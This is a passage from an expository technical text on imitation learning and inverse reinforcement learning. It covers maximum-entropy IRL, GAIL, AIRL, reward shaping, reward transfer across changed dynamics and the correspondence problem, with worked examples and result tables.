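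The grid was a favourable setting for feature matching. The learner had an exact model of how actions move it around, so it could plan through cells that no demonstration had visited. Its features also lined up perfectly with the real rewards. When the researchers told it which blocks had non-zero rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations. The copying methods had no model and no sensible rule for unseen cells.

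In a driving simulator, the same method imitated five styles from two minutes of driving each, including one in which the driver tried to hit other cars. It assigned collisions a positive weight for that style and a negative weight for a careful style. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could only judge the result by looking at it.

### Choosing the least committed explanation

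Matching totals usually leaves many possible answers. If a third route had a mixture of main road and lane, several combinations of the three could give the driver's averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the totals and otherwise has the highest *entropy*, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

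$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ lists its feature totals, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a better path is exponentially more likely than a worse one.

To find $\theta$, the learner makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient of their average log probability has a simple form:

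$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta.$$

The gradient is the average feature totals in the demonstrations, $\tilde f$, minus the totals expected under the current model. When the two are equal, the gradient is zero and learning stops, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

If the reward's only feature is minutes on the road and its weight starts at $\theta=0$, the model gives both routes equal probability, and the expected time is 6 minutes. The driver averages 5.2, so the gradient is $5.2-6=-0.8$. A step of size 1 makes $\theta=-0.8$, which raises the probability of the main road to 0.83 and lowers the expected time to 5.34 minutes. The next gradient is −0.14. The weight converges to $\theta\approx-1.1$, where the main road has a probability of 0.9. This time the weight has the right sign, because minutes were the only feature.

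A real map has too many paths to list, since their number grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from each stretch of road to the destination. They use these sums to calculate the probability of each turn. They then work forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each stretch, and from those the expected features.

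They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with more than 300,000 stretches of road. On 7,403 held-back trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. Two other forms of reward inference scored between 75% and 78%. The model used the same weights for every destination. The comparison did not include a behavioural clone, so it is evidence that inferred rewards can predict people's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they do so better than copying.

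The path formula is only approximate when actions have random results. A later version, based on the causal entropy assumption described earlier, handles this case. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this version the most popular form of reward inference at the time.

### GAIL: practice without a lasting reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner whose aim is to imitate should infer a reward at all. They derived the policy that results from inferring a reward by the causal-entropy method and then optimising it. A policy's *occupancy measure* $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is how often it visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted. If no reward function is ruled out or penalised, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Inferring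 a reward first therefore still produces a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as she does.

With few demonstrations, exact matching is a bad target, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happens to be missing from the recordings. GAIL aims for an approximate match by alternating between a classifier and a policy:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
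2. Train the classifier a little further to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy by one small step of reinforcement learning, with a reward for pairs that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. Return to step 1.

In total this minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, less an optional bonus for randomness. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, still gives GAIL's objective in this form.

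Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write the output of a perfectly trained classifier as

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

and the learner's reward as $\log D$. Suppose the learner chooses between the main road and the lane at random. The driver takes the main road 90% of the time, so $D$ is $0.9/1.4=0.64$ for the main road and $0.1/0.6=0.17$ for the lane, and the learner shifts towards the main road. If it goes too far and *always* takes the main road, $D$ falls to 0.47 there and rises to 1 for the lane, which now earns the higher reward. When the learner takes the main road exactly 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both.

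The classifier's score therefore measures the current gap between learner and driver, and once the gap closes the score is the same for everything either of them does. For trips of equal length, re-optimising it would not favour any route over any other. This is why GAIL belongs between the two camps. It practises in the environment and improves a score, as reward inference does, but what it leaves behind is a policy, as with cloning. If the council closes the road, there is no useful reward to re-optimise. (Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, is a later variant designed to extract a reusable reward from a similar classifier.)

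### How much better than cloning?

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, with networks of the same design. Each demonstration contributed about 50 state-action pairs. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Demonstrations | Clone | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
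| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, the clone did worse than random actions (−282), while GAIL equalled the demonstrator. More demonstrations closed most of the gap on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but not on the humanoid. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, the clone did better than GAIL with very few demonstrations, probably because the task is short and errors have little time to build up.

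I would not rely on the exact size of these gaps. Apart from Reacher and three simple classic tasks, each score came from a single trained policy, and some of the clones' scores were odd. On the simulated walking robot, the clone scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18. Spencer and colleagues' better-trained clones also did far better with 25 demonstrations. The advantage at four demonstrations is too large and consistent for weak training to explain all of it, but the results at 25 are less certain.

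### Practice, visited states or the reward?

GAIL's advantage might come from practising in the environment, trying to match the states the demonstrator visits as well as her actions, or using a reward. Cloning does none of these, so comparing the two methods can't show how much each contributes.

Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote the methods' objectives in a common form to compare them. Cloning minimises the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the states the demonstrator visited. GAIL and AIRL compare occupancy measures, so they also penalise a learner for visiting different states from the demonstrator. Cloning uses $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{learner})$, while AIRL uses $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$. As with the block-stacking robot, the order of the two distributions can change which imperfect policy counts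 as best.

To find out which difference mattered, they built a variant of AIRL called FAIRL, which keeps cloning's order but compares whole occupancy measures. Its objective splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)+E_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the cloning objective, so FAIRL is cloning plus a penalty for visiting states in the wrong proportions. Suppose a clone steers almost perfectly on the road but spends 20% of its time on the grass, where the driver never goes. The cloning term is almost unaffected. If the clone divides its time on the road among the same places in the same proportions as the driver, the penalty is $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. A perfect copy would make both terms zero, so the penalty matters only because real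 copies are imperfect.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper, a walking robot and a four-legged ant, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. FAIRL and AIRL both beat the clone by a wide margin in every case. With 32 demonstrations of HalfCheetah, the clone scored 872, FAIRL 8,302 and AIRL 8,347. FAIRL measures KL divergence in the same direction as cloning, so the direction can't be the main reason for the gap. The team concluded that the gap comes mainly from matching the states visited in the demonstrations.

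That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. FAIRL practised in the simulator and the clone did not, so the comparison still can't separate the effect of state matching from the effect of practice. The set-up also put the clone at a disadvantage, because the researchers followed the usual procedure for these benchmarks and kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. This removed 95% of the clone's examples, while the other methods could fill in the gaps by practising.

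The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence may still matter when the demonstrator has several ways of doing a task. Suppose half the drivers pass a parked car on the left and half on the right. A simple clone may average the two and hit the car. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that both cloning and GAIL often make this kind of mistake, and that a learner should minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$ because imitating any one of the ways is usually enough. Ghasemipour and colleagues accept that their own tasks couldn't settle whether the order matters.

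Other comparisons help to separate the three explanations, because each method has a different combination of ingredients:

| Method | Practice or a model | Learns from states it reaches itself | Leaves a reward to re-optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | no | no | no |
| DAgger | practice, plus the demonstrator's answers | yes | no |
| Feature matching | either | yes | weights, possibly wrong |
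| Maximum-entropy IRL | model | yes | yes |
| GAIL | practice | yes | no |

Practising with a poor reward can be worse than not practising. Ho and Ermon tested two methods descended from Abbeel and Ng's approach, which used rewards that were linear in a fixed set of features, and gave them as much practice as GAIL. With four demonstrations of the ant, these methods scored −2,053 and −5,744, compared with −70 for random actions, 1,612 for the clone and 3,187 for GAIL. Both methods did well on Hopper, which suggests that the fixed features suited that robot but not the ant.

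A lasting reward is not necessary either. GAIL doesn't produce one, and DAgger uses no reward at all. With 32 demonstrations of HalfCheetah, DAgger scored 8,418 in the comparison by Ghasemipour and colleagues, slightly above FAIRL and AIRL. DAgger used the same network as the failing clone, so the difference came from the extra states and the actions the demonstrator chose for them.

Matching states can work without demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew target distributions by hand, as lines and points in space, and trained a simulated arm to match them with the positions it visited. The arm learned to push an object towards its target, but did much worse than it could have with the task's real reward.

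These results suggest that practice and state matching are compatible explanations. To reach the right states, a learner has to find out where its actions lead, either by trying them or by using a model. The learner matches states through practice, using the classifier's temporary score to determine how to improve. A cleaner test would give a clone practice and state matching but no reward. The reweighting scheme of Spencer and colleagues would suit this test, but the standard benchmarks left it no room to show a benefit.

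The best case for the reward itself comes from Abbeel and Ng's grid. They credit their method's success to the compactness of the reward, since the learner had to estimate 64 numbers instead of an action for each of 16,384 cells. But their algorithm doesn't need to find the right reward weights, so the compact part was the list of feature totals to match. Someone who knows which features matter can make learning from few demonstrations much easier, and a reward is a convenient way to express that knowledge. The gain shouldn't all be credited to discovering what the demonstrator wanted.

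In *Learning from demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin asked whether it is worth estimating a reward when the aim is only to imitate. They compared reward inference with cloning, which they treated as a classification problem, in theory and in experiments. They said researchers had hardly addressed the question before and called their own answers partial.

### What it costs

Classical reward inference takes a lot of computation because the learner has to find the best policy for each new reward before it can adjust the reward again. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments ran for 30 rounds, so learning each driving style required solving 30 reinforcement learning problems. They proved that the algorithm stops, but their bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features, and with the square of the precision required. In maximum-entropy IRL, each gradient step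 requires a backward and a forward pass through the map. Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a limited set of reasonable routes for each trip.

The theory can also require many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 12,000 for 95% confidence of coming within one point of the demonstrator's return, assuming ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and returns of at most 10 points. This is a worst case, and their experiments needed far fewer.

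In each round, GAIL changes the policy only slightly before updating the classifier, so it avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem every time. It still needs a lot of practice. For HalfCheetah, Ho and Ermon used 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, 25 million in total, to learn from four demonstrations containing about 200 state-action pairs. The humanoid took 75 million steps. At 20 steps a second, a physical robot would have to run continuously for about two weeks, falling often, to take 25 million steps.

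Ho and Ermon acknowledge that in these tests GAIL used about as much practice as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. GAIL's advantage is that nobody has to write a reward function.

One suggestion is to start the learner from a cloned policy instead of random movements. Another is to learn a model of the environment and practise partly in that. Guided cost learning needs less real practice, but it works only if simple local models describe the dynamics well. Better starting points for practice, like those Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used in 2025, can also shorten the search.

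Whether GAIL is worth using in an unchanged environment depends on how hard demonstrations are to collect compared with practice. On HalfCheetah, 21 more demonstrations brought Ho and Ermon's clone from worse than random to 83% of the demonstrator's score. If a person can record those in an afternoon, building a simulator for millions of practice steps is hard to justify. On the humanoid, the clone reached only 59% even with 240 demonstrations, so building the simulator would have been the better choice.

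## When does an inferred reward still work after the environment or body changes?

A reward can fit everything the demonstrator did and still lead the learner to choose badly when an action's effect changes. The problem comes from *reward shaping*, which means adding extra points to a reward to speed up learning.

A learner that earns a point only when it reaches the shop may wander for a long time before it gets there. An engineer could add a point for each landmark on the way, but then the learner might circle one landmark for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained some well-known bugs in reward shaping and described a kind of shaping that avoids them. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and changes the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

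$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If the potential is higher near the shop, the learner gains points as it approaches and loses them again if it turns back. Over an endless trip the added terms come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the trip starts. It is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other change is sure to preserve the best policy unless we know something about the dynamics.

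Reward shaping is convenient for an engineer who wants to give a learner hints, but it complicates reward inference because the demonstrator's behaviour fits the true reward and all its shaped versions equally well.

### A reward with the old route built in

Suppose a car is at a junction S. Action L leads to a goal that pays 1 point per step for ever, and action R leads to a dead end that pays nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, being at the goal is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$ points, the dead end is worth 0, and the junction is worth $0.9\times10=9$. If we use these values as the potentials, the shaped reward is:

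| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, L | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Junction, R | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Goal, any action | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Dead end, any action | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

A learner that optimises the reward in the last column chooses L, as the demonstrator does. Suppose someone then swaps the controls, so that L leads to the dead end and R to the goal. The rewards in the last column are still 0 for L, −9 for R and 0 for everything else. Even if the learner recomputes its best policy with a perfect model of the new controls, it still chooses L and drives into the dead end. A clone would do the same. A learner that recomputes its policy with the true reward, which depends only on the state, chooses R because R now leads to the goal.

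The theorem holds under any dynamics, but the table fails after the swap because it records the shaping as a score for each *action*, and those scores came from the old effects of L and R. If the learner had instead stored the potentials and calculated $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ from the state it actually reaches, R would score 0 and L would score −9, and it would choose correctly.

The same difficulty arises with the loaded van that needs 40 metres to stop. A reward for pressing the brake 20 metres before the line and a reward for being stationary at the line both fit the car driver's recordings, but only the second would make the van brake in time.

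### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn the true reward without the shaping. They call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics under consideration. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier against a policy, as GAIL does, but gives the classifier a particular form:

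$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward estimate and $h$ serves as the potential. Each training round adjusts $g$ and $h$, then improves the policy using $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the designers discard $h$ and keep $g$ for use elsewhere.

Like GAIL's classifier, AIRL's outputs 0.5 everywhere by the end of training, but its formula includes the policy. An output of 0.5 therefore requires $e^f=\pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ retains the demonstrator's preferences.

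The remaining step is to divide $f$ correctly between $g$ and $h$. If $g$ could depend on the action, it could account for all of $f$ and would end up as the *advantage*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. The shaped column in the table above shows this advantage. Fu and colleagues therefore let $g$ depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, $g$ can recover the true reward up to a constant, while $h$ recovers the value of each state.

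This also requires *decomposable* dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked.

The junction example fails this condition. The goal and the dead end are linked because the junction leads to both, but nothing leads to the junction, so it has no link to either. The demonstrator passes through it once whatever she does, so we can't infer from her choices how much she likes being there. A reward that gives 5 points per step at the junction fits her behaviour perfectly and still works when the controls are swapped. But if the learner's car can also park at the junction, this reward makes parking worth $5/(1-0.9)=50$ points, against $5+9=14$ for driving to the goal, so the learner never leaves. If the demonstrator could have parked there too, her decision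 not to would have been evidence against that reward. Fu and colleagues note that the condition is satisfied if every state remains reachable and the agent can stay put in each one.

A reward that depends only on the state can't represent a driver's dislike of braking hard unless the description of the state includes how hard she is braking. On HalfCheetah, in its normal environment, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that could also depend on actions. The demonstrator scored 1,811.

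### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where one state gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and re-optimising the policy under new transition probabilities gave the best possible performance. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the re-optimised policy was only marginally better than acting at random.

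They then tested two larger changes. In one, a point had to reach a target in a maze, going round the left of a wall in training and round the right in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are average scores over five runs:

| What the learner kept from training | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
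|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. On the ant, it produced 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. With this reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, while the GAIL policy failed to move it forwards at all.

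The comparison with GAIL is uneven because the AIRL learners trained a new policy in each new setting, while GAIL's policy was not retrained. Some of the gap between −8.82 and −29.9 must come from that extra training.

Comparing the two AIRL rewards is more informative, because both learners practised in the new setting and only the one with the state-only reward succeeded. Practice alone was therefore not enough, and the form of the reward mattered a great deal.

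Both tests also avoided the correspondence problem. The disabled ant had the same list of joints and positions as the healthy one, so a reward defined on those numbers still applied. A reward defined on an ant's joint angles could not be computed for a robot with wheels.

### Why other researchers got worse results

AIRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to improve its policy, and the choice of algorithm affects whether the reward transfers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) compared two popular ones. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) learns only from experience collected with its current policy. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC) also reuses old experience, which makes it faster, and gives the learner a bonus for acting randomly.

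AIRL learned to copy the demonstrator faster and better when it used SAC, but the resulting rewards transferred badly. The rewards it learned with PPO transferred well, although training took 5 million steps instead of 1.5 million in the two training mazes, and 10 million instead of 3 million on the ant. In all five tests, the best combination was to learn the reward with PPO and then use SAC to train a policy on that reward in the new environment. The tests included more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice the normal length, and this combination came close to what SAC achieved with the true reward.

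This may explain why three studies found poor transfer with AIRL even after replacing its original algorithm with SAC. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who cite these studies in an expanded version of the paper, argue that SAC was an unfair choice for such tests.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Zhang and Zhou prove that SAC's randomness bonus leaves an extra term in the learned reward, which depends on the demonstrator's policy and therefore on the old dynamics. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) put more weight on the variance of training in a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They expect this variance to be higher when an algorithm reuses old experience. Either way, someone may not notice that an inferred reward is poor, because the version with SAC looks better in the training environment.

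All three papers also propose replacing decomposability with a condition that they consider more precise. Let $P$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator acts, and $I$ the identity matrix. The reward should transfer, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, if

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=\text{number of states}-1.$$

Roughly, this means that her behaviour can't lead to two or more separate parts of the environment that she would never leave once she entered them. The follow-up shows that if we draw the transition probabilities at random, the condition holds with high probability when there are many states. This is only modest reassurance about real environments, where a car, for example, can move only to a few nearby positions. However, the researchers extend the result to cases where they know the location of some obstacles.

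The condition also seems too weak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small environment, for a different purpose, that passes the test. It has two states, and the demonstrator earns a point whenever she is in state 1. Whatever she does, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, so

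$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-0.25&0.25\\0.75&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

One row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1, which is the number of states minus one. The two states are also linked. But the demonstrator's actions have no effect, so we can't infer what she wants from her behaviour. A state-only reward that *penalises* state 1 explains it just as well as the true one. A condition on where she goes can't be sufficient, because it doesn't account for whether she had any choice. This does not affect Fu and colleagues' recovery result for predictable environments, where states are linked only if her actions lead to different places.

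### Watching the demonstrator under two sets of dynamics

The learner can watch someone pursue the same goal under different dynamics instead of restricting the reward. If the shaped table were her reward, the demonstrator would still choose L at the junction after the controls were swapped. If the learner sees her choose R in the altered car, it can reject the table.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch worked out the general principle in 2021. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's summary of this and related results, a learner that knows the demonstrator's exact policy in one environment can determine her reward up to shaping, provided she makes better choices more often but never with certainty. To be sure the reward will transfer to any other dynamics, the learner must determine it up to a constant. Two environments are enough for this if their dynamics differ in the right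 way.

Behaviour in a single environment can't reveal errors in the reward that are shaping terms for that environment's dynamics. With two environments, a wrong reward goes undetected only if its error is a shaping term for both. Adding the same constant to every reward is always such an error, but it does no harm. With no limits on what the reward may depend on, the two environments identify it up to a constant if and only if constants are the only shaping terms they share, which a rank calculation can check.

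A real learner has only recordings of the demonstrator's behaviour, not her exact policy, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank check can then be badly misleading. They add a second environment to the two-state example. In it, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$. The two environments together pass the rank check however small $\beta$ is. But when $\beta$ is tiny, the demonstrator's actions have little effect in either environment, and the reward with the wrong sign still explains almost everything she does. In a third environment, where she can choose whether to remain in state 1, a learner with that reward leaves whenever possible, and its return is about 4.8 points below the best possible.

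They therefore replace the yes-or-no check with an angle. The undetectable errors for each environment form a flat subspace, like a plane through the origin. If the subspaces for two environments are almost parallel, a large error can be close to both of them, and a little noise in the recordings is enough to hide it. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between the two subspaces after setting aside the harmless constants. If the demonstrator is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the inferred reward in both environments, then under *any* dynamics the learner's shortfall is at most

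$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $c$ depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 degrees makes this limit about 91 times larger, so the inferred reward would have to fit the demonstrations 91 times more closely to give the same guarantee.

If the demonstrator was observed in only one environment, the guarantee weakens as the dynamics change. Even with a perfect fit to her behaviour, the limit on the shortfall is proportional to $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the subspaces for the old and new dynamics. Small changes are therefore fairly safe, but doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the limit. A reward learned from one driver can reasonably be used for a slightly heavier car, but not for one with swapped controls.

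These guarantees are far too loose to use as predictions. For the usual form of randomness in the demonstrator's choices, $1/c$ contains a factor that grows exponentially with the effective length of the task. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and a weight of 1 on randomness, that factor alone is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe only the worst case.

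Their experiment supports the general pattern. Two demonstrators moved around a grid where wind sometimes blew them one extra square, north for one and east for the other. The learner then used the inferred reward in two tests. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind, but the controls were rearranged so that each action did what another had done before. When stronger winds made the demonstrators' environments differ more, the rewards transferred better to both tests. But each demonstrator supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations, which is a lot for a small grid.

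### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations often cost more than changes to the environment. A robotics laboratory can quickly alter the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every recording. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which to request demonstrations:

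1. Request demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there would respond to small changes in each part of the reward. If behaviour wouldn't change, a demonstration there can't reveal that part.
3. Request the next demonstration where it would add the most information relative to what the learner already has. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

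Suppose earlier demonstrations have supplied 100 units of information about how much the driver values one destination and 1 unit about another. One more unit would increase what the learner knows about the first destination by 1% but double what it knows about the second, so the learner chooses a demonstration that adds a unit about the second.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial round, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments to choose from doesn't slow this decrease. In an environment outside the set, there is an additional error from any part of the reward that matters there but that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this error.

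They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, drawn from a set of ten environments or, for some methods, from only one of them. The researchers then measured its worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly varied" sets, all ten environments differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some were much more alike than others. The shortfalls below are multiplied by 100:

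| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner throughout | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Clone, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

The reward learned in one environment did worse than the policy cloned in one environment, even though the researchers re-optimised for the reward in every new environment and left the cloned policy unchanged. This reward could depend on actions as well as states, so it lacked the restriction to states that made AIRL's reward transfer. Evidently, re-optimising for a badly determined reward can work less well than reusing a cloned policy.

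Much of the benefit in the evenly varied sets came from the variety of the demonstrations. There, *robust imitation* (RIME), which learns a single policy from demonstrations in several environments and never re-optimises a reward, cut the clone's shortfall by about two thirds. In the unevenly varied sets, RIME did worse than the clone, and an inferred reward was much better only when the learner also chose where to observe.

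In a separate test with 100 small mazes, the learner, surprisingly, often asked to see the demonstrator in mazes where walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, she wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the places she can reach. When the learner could choose freely from the start, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took each maze in turn.

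The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. It also has to compute the best policy for every environment it considers. Villin and colleagues tested it only in environments small enough for this computation to be exact, and left larger ones to future work.

### Rewards that give no guidance away from the demonstrations

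Even a reward that is highest in the right place may be of little use for learning. In an example from *BC-IRL*, a point has to move to the centre of a flat area. Four demonstrations approach the centre from different directions, forming an X. AIRL and other methods based on maximum entropy learned rewards that were high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere. The reward was correctly high at the centre, but a learner that started between the arms of the X could not use it to work out which way to go.

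With practice from new starting points, the average squared distance between AIRL's learner and the goal fell from 0.53 after 5 million steps to 0.08 after 15 million, so the learner did eventually find the centre by accident. This error differs from the one at the junction, which no amount of practice would have fixed because the reward itself favoured the dead end.

To avoid this, BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy slightly using the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to bring them closer after the next update. The policy explores while it learns, so the reward has to give useful guidance in places the demonstrator never visited. In the example, the learned reward decreased smoothly in every direction from the centre, and the learner's squared distance from the goal was 0.04.

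A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target point. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, and the researchers then enlarged the cube. The dynamics did not change. The success rates were:

| Method | Cube 0.4 m wide | Cube 0.55 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL, reward re-optimised | 100% | 76% |
| BC-IRL, policy frozen | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL, reward re-optimised | 94% | 34% |
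| AIRL, policy frozen | 57% | 38% |
| Clone, policy frozen | 56% | 35% |

In the 0.4-metre cube, re-optimising helped both methods a lot. In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the original, AIRL's reward was so uninformative that a new policy trained on it did no better than the old policy or the clone. Retraining on an inferred reward helps only if the reward is still informative in the new environment.

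### Why the learner has to re-optimise after the change

A policy that has stopped learning can still fail in a new situation, even if it was trained on the correct reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, and rewarded it for getting the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way.

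The agent was given a correct reward rather than having to infer one. But on the training levels, running to the end earned exactly as much as getting the coin, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. After training, the agent kept its policy and no longer used the reward. It then behaved much like the clone that relied on the brake light, even though it had learned from a reward rather than from someone's actions.

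Further training with the coin in its new positions would have pushed the agent to change its behaviour, because running past the coin would no longer have earned a reward. The AIRL learners in the altered maze and on the disabled ant did train under the changed conditions. A policy trained on the inferred reward in the original maze and then frozen would probably have headed for the blocked route, however accurate the reward was.

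Such retraining is not always possible. A delivery van that has just driven onto ice can't safely learn by trial and error, so an inferred reward will help only if the van can detect the ice and already has a model of how it handles on a slippery road.

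## How do robots learn from people and from other robots?

The disabled ant could reuse a reward learned on a healthy ant because both bodies had the same list of joints. A person and a robot arm don't share a list of joints. Before the robot can learn from a recording of a person, someone has to describe the person's actions in terms that also apply to the robot, which is the correspondence problem in practice.

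Roboticists have described demonstrations as a series of poses, a series of changes in the world, or progress through a task. More recently, many have trained one large policy on recordings from many bodies and relied on training to find what the bodies have in common. Every description leaves something out, and a robot can use a demonstration only if its body can reproduce what the description keeps.

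### Copying poses

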